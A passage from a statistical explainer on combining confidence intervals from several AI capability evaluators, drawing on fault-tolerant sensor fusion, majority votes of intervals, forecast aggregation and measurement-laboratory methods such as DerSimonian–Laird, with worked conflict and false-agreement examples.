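None of the proofs depend on why a bound is false, so they also cover an evaluator who lies. With f = 1, a liar has much less influence than under plain intersection. Whatever a fifth evaluator reports, all of [36, 41] stays in the result, because A to D all allow those values. The result also can't extend beyond [34, 44], because fewer than three of A to D allow any value outside that range. The liar can therefore widen the result by up to 2 points at the bottom and 3 at the top but can't remove the true value. This protection fails if one of A to D is also wrong, because the liar already accounts for the one wrong interval the rule tolerates.

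Ivanov, Pajic and Lee, in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion for Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, study an attacker who controls some of a vehicle's sensors and tries to make the combined interval as wide as possible, so that the vehicle seems to be in danger. Each false interval must overlap the combined one to avoid detection. They prove that taking over the least precise sensors doesn't worsen the worst case, because an uncompromised but imprecise sensor could have widened the interval just as much. Taking over the most precise sensors can produce the worst case possible for that number of compromised sensors. E and F are the most precise evaluators in their groups, so by this reasoning the smallest stated margins deserve the closest checking.

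The order of reporting also matters, because an attacker who reports last can see where the honest intervals lie. Ivanov and colleagues simulated groups of three to five sensors. In one set-up, three sensors had intervals 5, 11 and 17 units wide, and one of the sensors was compromised. The combined interval averaged 10.8 units when the most precise sensor reported first and 13.6 when it reported last. In all their set-ups, reporting from most to least precise was never worse on average.

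The order in which sensors reported made a larger difference in the robot simulation in *Attack-Resilient Sensor Fusion* (2014), an earlier version of the work. The robot had four speed sensors, one of them under attack, and a target speed of 10 mph. The upper end of the combined interval exceeded the safety limit of 10.5 mph in about 17% of runs when the least precise sensors reported first, and in none when the most precise reported first.

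AI evaluators could submit sealed results and open them together instead of taking turns, so that nobody could adapt their report to the others. They could still compare harnesses and settings beforehand, as the institutes did in the joint tests, as long as nobody sees the others' scores.

A false report isn't evidence of dishonesty, since sensors that nobody has tampered with also fail from time to time. In *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2017) try to distinguish attacks from such temporary faults. This is easier with sensors that report many times a second than with evaluators who may test a model only once.

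### Choosing f with three to five evaluators

Ivanov and colleagues note that engineers usually set f conservatively high because the number of corrupted sensors is unknown. For example, they may use the largest whole number below n/2, which gives f = 1 for three or four evaluators and f = 2 for five. With two evaluators, the only choice is f = 0, because f = 1 would keep every value that either evaluator allows. This is a serious limitation because the joint tests produced so few separate measurements.

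Raising f widens the result even when every bound is true. For A to D alone, going from f = 0 to f = 1 doubles the width, from [36, 41] to [34, 44]. With five evaluators, f = 1 seems a reasonable default if their methods are independent and none has a record of false bounds, while f = 2 is safer if the margins cover only sampling error. If the margins are 95% confidence intervals, chance alone will sometimes produce more than f false bounds, so the result is only probably, not certainly, correct.

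The choice of f should reflect how many separate things could go wrong. If two of five evaluators use the same harness, one fault in it can make both their intervals wrong, so f = 1 isn't enough. We can set f = 2 or treat the two as one evaluator. No f below n/2 helps if most of the evaluators share an error.

Many decisions depend only on whether the true rate is above a threshold. Marzullo discusses a similar case, a valve that must open above a certain pressure to prevent an explosion. The valve should open if any part of the combined interval is above that pressure, even though it will sometimes open unnecessarily. By the same logic, a developer who has promised extra safeguards above 45% should apply them if any part of the combined interval is above 45%.

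Under the endpoint rule, this condition holds if at least f + 1 evaluators report an upper end of 45% or less. If at most f bounds are false, at least one of those evaluators must be right. In the conflict case, only B and D report an upper end that low, so the conclusion that the safeguards aren't required still follows if one bound is false, but not if two are. In the false-agreement case, B, D and F all do, so the conclusion still follows if two bounds are false. A developer can therefore include the tolerance in its promise, for example by committing to apply the safeguards unless at least two evaluators, or three for a more dangerous capability, each rule out a rate above 45%.

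## What does a vote among the intervals guarantee?

The counting rule needs a limit on the number of wrong intervals, and 95% confidence intervals don't guarantee one. Gasparin and Ramdas therefore ask how often a rule of this kind fails when each interval has its own chance of missing the true value. Their majority vote keeps every value that lies in more than half of the K intervals.

With five intervals, the vote is the counting rule with f = 2, except that it doesn't fill any gaps. The result is [34, 44] in the false-agreement case, and [34, 44] plus [45, 46] in the conflict case. The vote adds a guarantee that holds even when nobody knows how many intervals are wrong.

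### A floor that needs no independence

Suppose that each interval misses the true value with probability at most α. The proof takes four steps:

1. The vote loses the true value only if at least half of the intervals miss it. In other words, S, the share of intervals that miss, must be at least 1/2.
2. Over repeated uses, S averages at most α. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however closely the misses are related.
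3. Markov's inequality limits how often S can be large. If a quantity is never negative and averages m, it reaches a level t at most a fraction m/t of the time, since otherwise its average would exceed m.
4. With m = α and t = 1/2, the vote loses the true value with probability at most 2α.

For 95% intervals, the vote's coverage is therefore at least 90%, regardless of how many evaluators there are or how much they share. Plain intersection guarantees only 1 − Kα, which falls with each added evaluator.

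The guarantee is slightly better with an odd number of evaluators. With five, the vote fails only if at least three miss, so t is 3/5 and the floor rises to 91.7%. No general proof can improve on this figure. Suppose either all five intervals contain the true value or exactly three miss it. There are ten possible groups of three, and each evaluator belongs to six. If each group misses together 0.83% of the time, every evaluator misses 5% of the time and the vote fails 8.3% of the time.

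Such a pattern would be a strange coincidence. The vote's coverage is 99.9% if the five intervals miss independently and 95% if they always miss together.

### Requiring more or fewer votes

The same proof works for other thresholds. If we keep the values that lie in more than a share τ of the intervals, the true value is lost only when at least a share 1 − τ of them miss it. Markov's inequality then gives a coverage of at least

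1 − α/(1 − τ).

With τ = 0, a value needs only one vote, so the result is the union of the intervals and the floor is 1 − α. With τ = 1 − 1/K, a value needs every vote, so the result is the intersection and the floor is 1 − Kα, the Bonferroni figure. In the notation of the fault-tolerant rules, requiring K − f votes gives a floor of 1 − Kα/(f + 1).

The table applies this to five 95% intervals. The last two columns replace one of the five with an interval that always misses the true value, as would happen with E or F if its set-up were faulty enough.

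| Votes required | Floor, all five at 95% | Coverage if independent | Floor, one always misses | Coverage if the other four are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (intersection) | 75% | 77.4% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 87.5% | 97.7% | 80% | 81.5% |
| 3 (majority) | 91.7% | 99.9% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 2 | 93.8% | over 99.9% | 93.3% | over 99.9% |
| 1 (union) | 95% | over 99.9% | 95% | over 99.9% |

If all five evaluators are honest and independent, requiring four votes provides more than 95% coverage. Gasparin and Ramdas give a formula for finding this threshold. Requiring four votes makes the result narrower than a lower threshold would, but a single faulty evaluator then lowers coverage to about 81%.

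### When the miss rates are unknown and unequal

The most important result for AI evaluators is a bound on the vote's coverage when the intervals don't have their stated coverage. If evaluator k's interval misses at an unknown rate αₖ, Step 2 of the proof still works with α replaced by the average of the αₖ, so the vote's coverage is at least 1 minus twice the average miss rate. Gasparin and Ramdas mention honest evaluators whose intervals undercover by mistake and malevolent evaluators, and the proof applies equally to both.

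Suppose four of five intervals have their stated 95% coverage and the fifth always misses the true value. The average miss rate is (4 × 5% + 100%)/5, or 24%, so a majority vote has at least 1 − 2 × 24%, or 52%, coverage. This lower bound rises to 1 − 1.2/3, or 60%, because the expected number of misses is 1.2 and the vote fails only if at least three intervals miss. The intersection of all five intervals has 0% coverage.

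The 60% floor is low because it uses only the average miss rate. It therefore has to cover a group in which all five evaluators miss 24% of the time and exactly three miss together whenever any do. If we know that only one evaluator's bounds are wrong, the vote fails only when at least two of the other four miss. That happens at most 10% of the time, however their misses depend on each other, which gives the 90% in the table. If the four are independent, the coverage is 98.6%.

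The vote is less effective when every margin is somewhat too small. Suppose five evaluators' intervals miss the true value independently, and differences in set-up reduce the true coverage of each stated 95% interval to 78%, as in the earlier example with 400 attempts. The majority vote then contains the true value about 93% of the time, and the intersection about 29%. If each interval's true coverage is only 47%, as with 2,260 attempts, the vote contains the true value only 44% of the time, which is worse than relying on one evaluator, because each interval is now wrong more often than it is right.

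### How wide is the result?

Every value the vote keeps lies in more than half of the K intervals. Adding up the widths of all the intervals therefore counts each kept value more than K/2 times, so the set of kept values can be at most twice as wide as the average interval. For a general threshold τ, the limit is the average width divided by τ.

Gasparin and Ramdas also prove that the result is never wider than the widest interval if the threshold is at least one half. At lower thresholds it can be wider, which is one reason for choosing a majority. In the conflict case, the intervals have widths of 12, 10, 12, 10 and 4, and the two pieces of the result have a combined width of 11.

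The vote can still produce an interval wider than the average input. If three nested intervals have widths of 10, 8 and 3, the vote returns the middle one, with a width of 8, while picking an interval at random would give an average width of 7.

Evaluators who want guaranteed 95% coverage can start from wider intervals. *Class conditional conformal prediction for multiple inputs by p-value aggregation* (2025), which combines several predictions about the same object, uses inputs with a miss rate of α/2 to raise the vote's guaranteed coverage to 1 − α. For A to D this means 97.5% intervals. With normal errors, their margins grow by 14% and the vote gives about [33.3, 44.7]. Guaranteeing 95% for the intersection required widening the margins by 27%, yet gave a narrower range, [34.4, 42.4]. The corrected intersection is therefore the better rule if every bound has its stated coverage, while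 the vote gives a wider range but protects against false bounds.

Gasparin and Ramdas tested the vote on data about Parkinson's disease. Four algorithms predicted the severity of patients' symptoms from voice recordings, and each gave 95% prediction intervals for 875 test cases. The vote's result contained the true score in 95.1% of cases. Its average width was 29.5 points, slightly below the algorithms' average of 31.5. But one algorithm, a random forest, had 94.9% coverage with a width of only 13.3, so the vote's result was more than twice as wide as the best algorithm's. All four algorithms had roughly their stated coverage, so the test shows little about how well the vote works when the stated coverage is wrong.

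### Where the vote breaks down

With two evaluators, more than half means both, so the vote is the same as intersecting their intervals and does not protect against a false bound.

The result may also split into separate pieces. In Gasparin and Ramdas's simulation, which combined twenty related prediction intervals, this happened in less than 1% of runs. It can't happen when all the intervals share a point. But a false bound that causes a conflict can easily split the result, as E's does. Filling the gap between the pieces, as Marzullo does, keeps the guarantee. The result can also be empty, for example if no two of three intervals overlap.

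Some evaluators may deserve more influence than others, so the vote can be weighted. Each interval gets a weight, the weights add up to 1, and we keep the values covered by intervals with more than half of the total weight. Coverage is then at least 1 minus twice the weighted average of the miss rates. In the example above, if the group had given E half the weight of each other evaluator because of a poor record, the guaranteed minimum would rise from 52% to 69%. Giving E twice the weight of each other evaluator would lower it to 27%.

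These weights have to be fixed before anyone sees the intervals. Statisticians often weight results by the inverse square of their margins, which favours narrow intervals. In the conflict case, this would give E 65% of the weight. E could then outvote all the other evaluators combined, and the result would be E's own interval, [45, 49]. In the false-agreement case, F would outvote the others in the same way. Weights based on each evaluator's past accuracy avoid this problem, provided there is a record of it.

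Another variant processes the intervals in random order, takes a vote after each one, and keeps only the values that survive every vote. The result is never wider than the ordinary majority vote and has the same guaranteed floor of 1 − 2α. However, it gives much less protection against a single faulty evaluator. The second vote keeps only values that lie in both of the first two intervals, so a false interval in either position rules out the true value. In both the conflict case and the false-agreement case, this happens in 40% of the possible orders, whereas the ordinary vote always keeps the true value, 38.

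Randomising the voting threshold can restore the full 1 − α coverage without wider input intervals. Gasparin and Ramdas advise against this when people are involved in the analysis, because someone could redraw the threshold until it gives a convenient answer.

### Recent extensions

Researchers have since used votes mainly to combine the outputs of algorithms. *Conformalized Super Learner* (2026) uses a weighted vote as a compromise between the intersection and the union, because one interval that is too narrow can destroy the intersection's coverage and one that is too wide can make the union uninformative. *Derandomizing Simultaneous Confidence Regions for Band-Limited Functions* (2025) applies votes to confidence bands built from random subsets of the same data, so that the result depends less on which subsets were drawn.

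*Fuzzy Prediction Sets* (2025) replaces the yes-or-no vote with a degree of evidence against each value. A 95% interval can count as evidence of strength 20 against each value outside it and 0 against each value inside. If the interval has its stated coverage, the evidence against the true value averages at most 1. This makes it an e-value, a measure of evidence that remains valid when averaged over evaluators, even dependent ones. In the conflict case, the average evidence is 4 against 38%, 8 against 45.5% and 16 against 48.5%. Keeping the values with average evidence below 10 reproduces the majority vote, and keeping those below 20 gives the union. Publishing the average evidence against every value would let readers see how many evaluators exclude each one, which a threshold hides.

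A third extension is less suitable for false bounds, because its guarantee assumes that every source's intervals have their stated coverage. *Exact grid-free confidence-region computation from dependent p-value functions under arbitrary dependence* (2026) covers sources that report an interval for every confidence level, not just one. Its adaptive rule applies several vote thresholds at once, so nobody has to choose a single threshold, and widens the intervals to account for the extra checks. Under the coverage assumption, the guarantee holds for any dependence between the sources.

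With the default settings and five evaluators, the strictest threshold requires a value to lie in all five 99.9% intervals, so any one evaluator can rule a value out. If the margins in the conflict case come from normal curves, only values between about 44.1% and 44.5% meet this requirement, and the true rate of 38% is far outside that range. So a method that is valid under any dependence can still fail badly when one of its inputs is false.

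### Averages and medians of the interval ends

Forecasters have tested simpler rules, which combine the lower ends and the upper ends separately. The average rule takes the mean lower end and the mean upper end, and the median rule takes the median of each set of ends. The quartile rule takes the lower quartile of the lower ends and the upper quartile of the upper ends. The envelope runs from the lowest lower end to the highest upper end.

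The linear pool averages the probabilities that the forecasters assign to each value, rather than the ends of their intervals. *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* (Shandross, Howerton and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one forecaster expects 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and another expects 120 with a standard deviation of 5. Averaging the quantiles of their bell curves, including the ends of their intervals, gives 110 with a standard deviation of 7.5, which does not reflect the 20-point disagreement. The linear pool also centres on 110, but its standard deviation is 12.7 because it treats the disagreement as part of the uncertainty.

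For the two running cases, the rules give these ranges:

| Rule | Conflict case | False-agreement case |
|---|---|---|
| Plain intersection | empty | [40, 41] |
| Majority vote | [34, 44] and [45, 46] | [34, 44] |
| Average of the ends | [36, 45.6] | [35, 44.6] |
| Median of the ends | [34, 46] | [34, 44] |
| Quartiles | [34, 48] | [34, 46] |
| Linear pool, 95% range | [32.8, 48.3] | [32.8, 46.0] |
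| Envelope | [31, 49] | [31, 48] |

Every rule except plain intersection gives an interval that contains the true rate, 38. The average has the advantage of being narrow, but a single evaluator can shift it by any amount. If E had reported 80 ± 2, the average would have been [42.6, 52.2], which excludes the true rate. The median would have stayed at [34, 46].

The vote's guarantee also holds for the median range. If a value lies in more than half of the intervals, more than half of the lower ends are at or below it and more than half of the upper ends are at or above it. The median range therefore contains everything the majority vote keeps, and its coverage is at least as high. It is always a single interval. With five evaluators it is the endpoint rule with f = 2, so small changes in the reports move it only slightly.

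### Tests on human forecasters

Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, compared these rules on questions with known answers. In their first data set, 33 bank traders and 62 students had given 90% intervals for 20 quantities, such as the length of the Orinoco River or the number of pharmacies in Germany. The intervals were far too narrow, containing the answer only 33% of the time on general knowledge and 22% on economics and finance.

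Park and Budescu repeatedly drew 64 of these people at random, divided them into groups of various sizes and combined the intervals within each group. Averages and medians improved coverage a little, but it stayed well below 90% even in large groups. The envelope's coverage approached 100%. The quartile rule's coverage was much closer to 90% than that of the average or the median, and it improved little with groups larger than four.

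In a second data set, 25 students gave 80% intervals for 48 quantities, including car prices and the records of basketball teams. Neither the average nor the median ever exceeded 65% coverage. The quartile rule reached 81.5% with groups of eight.

The ranking changed when people were only slightly overconfident. In a third data set, 63 business students forecast the prices of 40 stocks, and their 90% intervals contained the actual price 82% of the time. With groups of four or more, the quartile rule produced coverage above the 90% target, and the median did best. Park and Budescu conclude that the quartile rule suits strongly overconfident groups, the median suits mildly overconfident ones, and the envelope may be the best choice for only a few forecasters.

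There is less evidence on width. Park and Budescu plotted widths for only two questions from the first data set. For those questions, the envelope became very wide in large groups, while the averages and quartiles kept a fairly constant width. They didn't compare widths systematically, since the questions used units as different as years and customers.

Professionals showed a similar pattern. Park and Budescu describe an experiment by Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler in which 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage firm gave 90% intervals for five quantities up to three months ahead. With groups of 20, the envelope contained the true value nearly 100% of the time, while the average and median intervals were still overconfident. In the published study, *Combining Interval Forecasts*, Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2017) found that the best rule depends on how overconfident the forecasters are and how much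 their errors depend on one another.

Averaging probably helped so little because the students' errors were dependent. If four forecasters make independent errors and each states half the margin they should, averaging restores 95% coverage, because the average's error is typically half as large as a single forecaster's. The students' averages improved far less than this, even in groups of sixteen, which suggests that many of their errors were in the same direction.

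### Tests on epidemic models

During the COVID-19 pandemic, research teams submitted weekly forecasts of US deaths to a shared hub. Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, used the hub's forecasts from 60 models for the whole country, the 50 states and Washington, DC, over 74 to 78 test weeks. They judged the combined 95% intervals with the interval score, where lower is better. The score is the interval's width plus 40 times the distance by which it misses the true value. In the false-agreement case, for example, the intersection [40, 41] scores 1 + 40 × 2 = 81, and the majority vote's [34, 44] scores 10.

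For weekly deaths, the median scored about 8% better than the average, and weighting the models by their past scores did about 12% better. For cumulative deaths, where some models produced extreme outliers, the median did 65% better than the average and the weighted method 32% better. The envelope was the worst rule on both, and its score for weekly deaths was more than three times the average's (higher is worse). Using only the model with the best record, instead of combining models, did 20% worse than the average on weekly deaths.

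Taylor and Taylor also tried trimming, which drops some of the ends before averaging the rest. Exterior trimming drops the lowest lower ends and the highest upper ends, to correct for intervals that are too wide. Interior trimming drops the highest lower ends and the lowest upper ends, to correct for intervals that are too narrow. On cumulative deaths, interior trimming improved on the untrimmed average by 46%, exterior trimming by 5%, and symmetric trimming, which drops both extremes of each set of ends, by 60%. *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* recommends interior trimming for linear pools when forecasters are overconfident and not very diverse.

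The interval score combines coverage and width, so it doesn't show whether a rule reaches its stated rate. An earlier version of *Multi-model ensembles in infectious disease and public health* measured coverage directly on influenza forecasts. The linear pools had some of the widest intervals and coverage well above the stated rate. The median had narrower intervals, coverage close to the stated rate and the best overall score, while the average of the ends performed worst. The ranking depends on the forecasts, though. Shandross and colleagues note that a trimmed linear pool did best for longer-term COVID-19 predictions, where the models were more overconfident. For hospital admissions in England, *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions* found that the 90% intervals from the average of three models had only 76% coverage two weeks ahead.

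### What carries over to AI evaluators

People are overconfident because they overestimate what they know, while an AI evaluator's stated error is too small because its formula omits the harness, the prompt and the scoring rule. Both make the intervals too narrow, and averaging them won't reliably correct this. The epidemic forecasts also support using medians when some reports may be far off, as the theory does.

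The weights that did well on weekly deaths are harder to use for safety evaluations. Taylor and Taylor could calculate them because the hub learned the number of deaths every week. Nobody learns a model's true success rate on a set of hazardous tasks, and an evaluator may test a given model only once. Taylor and Taylor also had many more intervals to combine. With only three or four, the quartiles of the interval ends are hardly different from the envelope, and symmetric trimming of three ends leaves only the median.

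For three to five evaluators who seem independent, the median of the ends is a sensible default if most of the stated margins are believable. If the margins cover only sampling error, the vote and the median can both fail, because neither widens the stated intervals. The linear pool allows for disagreement between evaluators, but it requires an assumption about the shape of each one's errors. It too is centred on the wrong value if most evaluators err in the same direction.

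## How do measurement laboratories combine results whose stated uncertainties are too small?

National measurement laboratories regularly measure the same sample to check that they agree, and their results often scatter by more than the stated uncertainties can explain. In 2011, the chemists Michael Thompson and Stephen Ellison called this excess scatter "dark uncertainty" because a laboratory can't find it in its own data. It shows only when several laboratories compare results. Measurement laboratories try to estimate the missing uncertainty and include it in the combined result, whereas votes and medians leave the stated margins unchanged.

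### How large the excess scatter can be

Dixson, Pintar and colleagues (2026), in *Titanic overconfidence*, re-analysed three measurements of lines about 13 nanometres wide, similar in size to features on a computer chip. A transmission electron microscope gave 12.9 ± 0.3 nm, a scanning electron microscope 13.4 ± 0.2 nm and X-ray scattering 12.6 ± 0.3 nm, all at 95% coverage. The last two intervals don't overlap. If we trust the three stated margins, the combined result has a margin of about ±0.15 nm, which would meet the industry's 2028 target of ±0.17 nm. When Dixson and colleagues allowed for dark uncertainty, the margin grew roughly fivefold, to ±0.8 nm.

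Chemists and physicists also have to combine results whose stated uncertainties are too small. The *NIST Consensus Builder User's Manual* (Koepke, Lafarge and colleagues, 2020) describes six institutes that measured a pollutant, PCB 28, in river or sea sediment. The reported values had a standard deviation of 1.48 nanograms per gram, almost three times the typical stated uncertainty of 0.545. The *NIST Decision Tree for Consensus Building* (Possolo, 2025) shows that the same ratio was just over two for seven laboratories that measured the density of a sample of deuterated water. Hundreds of experiments have measured Newton's gravitational constant, and their results still differ far more than their stated uncertainties can explain. Researchers moved one apparatus from France to the United States to look for the cause.

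### The inverse-variance mean

Laboratories usually state a standard uncertainty, which is comparable to a standard error. We can apply their methods to the running example by treating each evaluator's margin as two standard uncertainties, so A's ±6 gives a standard uncertainty of 3 points and E's ±2 gives 1 point.

The traditional way to combine results is the inverse-variance mean. Each reported value xᵢ with standard uncertainty uᵢ gets the weight wᵢ = 1/uᵢ², and

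combined value = Σwᵢxᵢ / Σwᵢ, with standard uncertainty 1/√Σwᵢ.

If all the laboratories measure the same quantity without bias and their stated uncertainties are right, no other weighted average has a smaller typical error than this one. In the conflict case, this weighted average is 44.2 ± 1.6, about 6 points above the true rate of 38%. E gets 65% of the weight, as it would in a vote weighted the same way.

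The margin depends only on the stated uncertainties, so it doesn't show how much the evaluators disagreed. The same was true when we multiplied B's and E's bell curves.

Adding evaluators doesn't make the stated margin more reliable. In the earlier example, with 400 attempts per evaluator and a 3-point scatter between set-ups, a 95% interval around the inverse-variance mean of five evaluators contains the true value only 78% of the time. A single evaluator's interval has the same coverage, because averaging shrinks the true error and the stated margin at the same rate.

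### Cochran's Q

Cochran's Q is the standard check for dark uncertainty. For each laboratory, we take the distance between its value and the inverse-variance mean, divide it by the laboratory's standard uncertainty and square the result. Q is the sum of these squares. If the n stated uncertainties are right, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, so its mean is n − 1.

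In the conflict case, Q is 25.4, compared with an expected value of about 4. Chance would produce a value at least this large about once in 24,000 trials. In the false-agreement case, Q is 5.9, and chance would produce a value at least that large 21% of the time. The test therefore does not indicate a problem with F, although the inverse-variance mean, 40.9 ± 1.6, misses the true rate here too.

The usual 5% threshold is arguably too strict for this test. The Consultative Committee for Thermometry (CCT) oversees international comparisons of temperature standards. Its Working Group for Key Comparisons recommends rejecting consistency whenever the probability is 10% or less, in its *Guide to the Analysis of CCT Key Comparison Results* (2026). Possolo, Koepke and colleagues explain in *Decision Tree for Key Comparisons* that failing to detect dark uncertainty does more harm than a false alarm,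 and warn that the test has little power with fewer than ten laboratories.

There are far fewer AI evaluators than that. If each made 400 attempts and the scatter between set-ups were the same 3 points, Q would exceed the 10% threshold 76% of the time with ten evaluators, 54% with five and 40% with three. A Q below the threshold from three evaluators is therefore very weak evidence that their margins are right.

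### Widening every margin by the same factor

The oldest remedy for a large Q is to multiply the margin of the combined result by the Birge ratio, √(Q/(n − 1)), if that ratio is above 1. The ratio, named after the physicist Raymond Birge, is the factor by which all the stated uncertainties would have to grow for Q to equal its expected value.

The Birge ratio in the conflict case is 2.5, so the result becomes 44.2 ± 4.1, or [40.1, 48.2]. This interval is wider but still excludes 38. Multiplying every uncertainty by the same number leaves the relative weights unchanged, so E still has 65% of the weight and the centre stays at 44.2.

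The Birge ratio is the right correction if every evaluator has understated its margin by the same factor. That could happen if they all treated repeated attempts at the same tasks as independent, a mistake that Im avoided by resampling whole tasks. But differences in harness, prompt or scoring add error of roughly the same size to every result, however many attempts the evaluator made. The smallest stated margins are then too small by the largest factor, so those results get too much weight, and the Birge ratio does not correct this.

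### Adding a spread between laboratories

A random-effects model treats the missing error as something to add. It describes each reported value as

xᵢ = μ + λᵢ + εᵢ,

where μ is the true value, εᵢ is the error that laboratory i's stated uncertainty covers, and λᵢ is a further error particular to that laboratory. The λᵢ have an average of zero and a standard deviation τ, which measures the dark uncertainty. "Random" here only means that nobody knows their values. A laboratory's λᵢ may be the same every time it measures.

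The most widely used way to estimate τ comes from medicine, where Rebecca DerSimonian and Nan Laird devised it in 1986 for combining clinical trials. Koepke (2019), in *Consensus Building*, gives the formula

τ² = (Q − (n − 1)) / (Σwᵢ − Σwᵢ²/Σwᵢ),

with τ set to zero if the result is negative. The top of the fraction is the amount by which Q exceeds its expected value, and the bottom converts this into squared percentage points. We then recalculate the weighted mean with the weights 1/(uᵢ² + τ²).

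In the conflict case, the excess is 25.4 − 4 = 21.4 and the denominator is 0.845, so τ² is 25.4 and τ is 5.0 points. (Q and τ² are equal here by coincidence.) E's total uncertainty rises from 1 point to 5.1 and A's from 3 to 5.9, so the two now have almost equal weight. E's share of the weight falls from 65% to 24%, and the result is 41.0 ± 5.0, or [36.0, 46.0], which contains 38.

In the false-agreement case, Q is slightly above 4, so the method adds a spread of 1.5 points even though the results passed the test. The combined result is 40.3 ± 2.3, and its lower end, 37.9, is just low enough to include the true rate.

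Dixson and colleagues advise against adding uncertainty only until the Q test passes. A set of results passes as soon as its scatter is no longer very improbable, when the assumed uncertainty may still be far too small. For Dixson and colleagues' line widths, adding 0.25 nm to each standard uncertainty (by adding the squares) was enough to pass at the 10% level, but the estimated dark uncertainty was 0.5 nm. In the conflict case, adding 2.4 points is enough to pass, but the result is then [38.7, 44.7], which does not include 38.

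The DerSimonian–Laird method doesn't identify which evaluator is wrong, so E's report still makes the combined estimate 3 points too high. A more extreme report would shift the estimate further. If E had reported 80 ± 2, the result would be about 47 ± 24, which contains the true rate but is too wide to help much with decisions about safeguards.

### When there are only a few laboratories

Five results give only a rough estimate of τ. In the conflict case, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.8 to 11.6 points. Possolo and colleagues found the same problem in four laboratories' measurements of tin in tomato paste. Q was 3.9, close to the expected 3, and the estimate of τ was 0.6 milligrams per kilogram, but the confidence interval ran from 0 to 8.8, and its upper end was eight times the typical stated uncertainty.

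The original DerSimonian–Laird method treats its estimate of τ as exact, so its margins tend to be too narrow. Joachim Hartung and Guido Knapp developed a correction that changes two things. It calculates the standard uncertainty of the combined value from the observed scatter,

√( Σwᵢ(xᵢ − m)² / ((n − 1)Σwᵢ) ),

where m is the combined value and the wᵢ are the new weights. It also takes the multiplier from Student's t distribution, which allows for the small number of results. For a 95% interval, the multiplier is 2.78 with five evaluators, 4.30 with three and 12.7 with two.

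In the conflict case, the first change reduces the standard uncertainty from 2.5 to 1.9 points, but the second widens the interval by more than the first narrows it, giving 41.0 ± 5.3. Some statisticians don't allow the first change to reduce the uncertainty, and that rule would give ±7.0. In the false-agreement case, the correction gives 40.3 ± 3.1, so the true rate is no longer right at the edge of the interval.

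When all the evaluators are equally precise and every error follows a bell curve, the corrected interval has exactly 95% coverage, however large the dark uncertainty is. For five evaluators with 400 attempts each and a 3-point scatter between set-ups, the correction would raise coverage from 78% to 95% by widening the margin from the inverse-variance mean's ±2.1 to an average of ±4.5.

With only two evaluators, the range is too wide to be useful. B and E alone would give 42 ± 70, which is wider than the whole scale from 0 to 100%. This is because two conflicting results contain almost no information about how far off a typical evaluator is.

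Koepke and colleagues consider the DerSimonian–Laird method most suitable for ten or more laboratories and recommend a Bayesian method for fewer. The Bayesian method starts with a rough expectation of how large τ might be, updates it with the data, and includes the remaining uncertainty about τ in the final margin of error. They acknowledge that the initial expectation strongly influences the result when there are few laboratories. AI evaluators could base their initial expectation on earlier joint tests, but only three exist, and in some the institutes deliberately varied their set-ups.

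### Leaving out inconsistent results

Random-effects models keep every result. The statistician Maurice Cox proposed instead finding the largest consistent subset, the largest group of laboratories whose results pass a chi-squared test. This subset resembles the maximal consistent subsets of intervals, except that agreement is tested with Q.

Removing E from the conflict case reduces Q to 2.5, below the expected value of 3, and no other group of four passes at the 5% level. The inverse-variance mean of A to D is 38.9 ± 2.7, the most accurate result here. But in the false-agreement case all five evaluators pass together, so the method keeps F and returns 40.9 ± 1.6.

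It also reacts abruptly to small changes. Suppose E had reported 43.4. The five results would narrowly fail the test, and keeping the most consistent group of four would exclude E and give 38.9 ± 2.7. If E had reported 43.3, the five results would narrowly pass and give 41.8 ± 1.6. Lowering E's result by 0.1 points therefore raises the combined value by almost 3 points and makes it look more precise.

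Possolo and colleagues reject the method for a different reason. They think a value should never be excluded just because it is far from the others, even if a test labels it an outlier, since the outlying laboratory may be the one that is right. They want a documented technical reason. In the tomato-paste comparison, for example, four laboratories reported between 224 and 231 milligrams per kilogram, and a fifth reported 209.8. The organisers excluded the fifth because it had departed significantly from the agreed procedure.

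The table shows how the methods compare.

| Method | Conflict case | Contains 38? | False-agreement case | Contains 38? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-variance mean | 44.2 ± 1.6 | no | 40.9 ± 1.6 | no |
| Mean widened by the Birge ratio | 44.2 ± 4.1 | no | 40.9 ± 1.9 | no |
| Largest consistent subset | 38.9 ± 2.7 | yes | 40.9 ± 1.6 | no |
| DerSimonian–Laird | 41.0 ± 5.0 | yes | 40.3 ± 2.3 | yes, barely |
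| DerSimonian–Laird with Hartung and Knapp's correction | 41.0 ± 5.3 | yes | 40.3 ± 3.1 | yes |

### The linear pool

Measurement laboratories also use the linear pool, the forecasters' rule that gave a range of roughly 33 to 48% in the conflict case. The rule dates to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace.

The pool is usually wider than a random-effects result because it doesn't assume that errors cancel out. If a hundred laboratories all reported 40 with a standard uncertainty of 3, the pool's standard uncertainty would also be 3, while that of their inverse-variance mean would be 0.3. For PCB 28, the pool's standard uncertainty was twice that of the DerSimonian–Laird method (1.55 against 0.77). In a comparison of cholesterol measurements that Koepke presents, it was almost five times as large.

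This caution makes sense for a reader who believes that one of the evaluators is about right but can't tell which. If their errors are independent, the pool loses most of the benefit of having several evaluators.

### The NIST Decision Tree

In 2021 NIST published a guide to choosing among these methods, which is now a free web tool. It applies up to three tests to the results. The first uses Q to check whether they are consistent. If they are not, the others check whether they lie symmetrically around their centre and whether they follow a bell curve.

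| Consistent? | Symmetrical? | Bell-shaped? | Recommended method |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | not asked | yes | DerSimonian–Laird, under the name "adaptive weighted average" |
| yes | not asked | no | weighted median |
| no | yes | yes | Bayesian random effects, with bell-shaped laboratory errors |
| no | yes | no | the same, with a Laplace distribution for the laboratory errors |
| no | no | not asked | the same, with a lopsided distribution |

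In the first row, where Q shows no problem, the tree still recommends DerSimonian–Laird over the plain inverse-variance mean, in case the test missed some dark uncertainty. The test does miss it in the false-agreement case, which falls in this row. The conflict case falls in the third row, but only narrowly, because its five results nearly fail the test for a bell shape.

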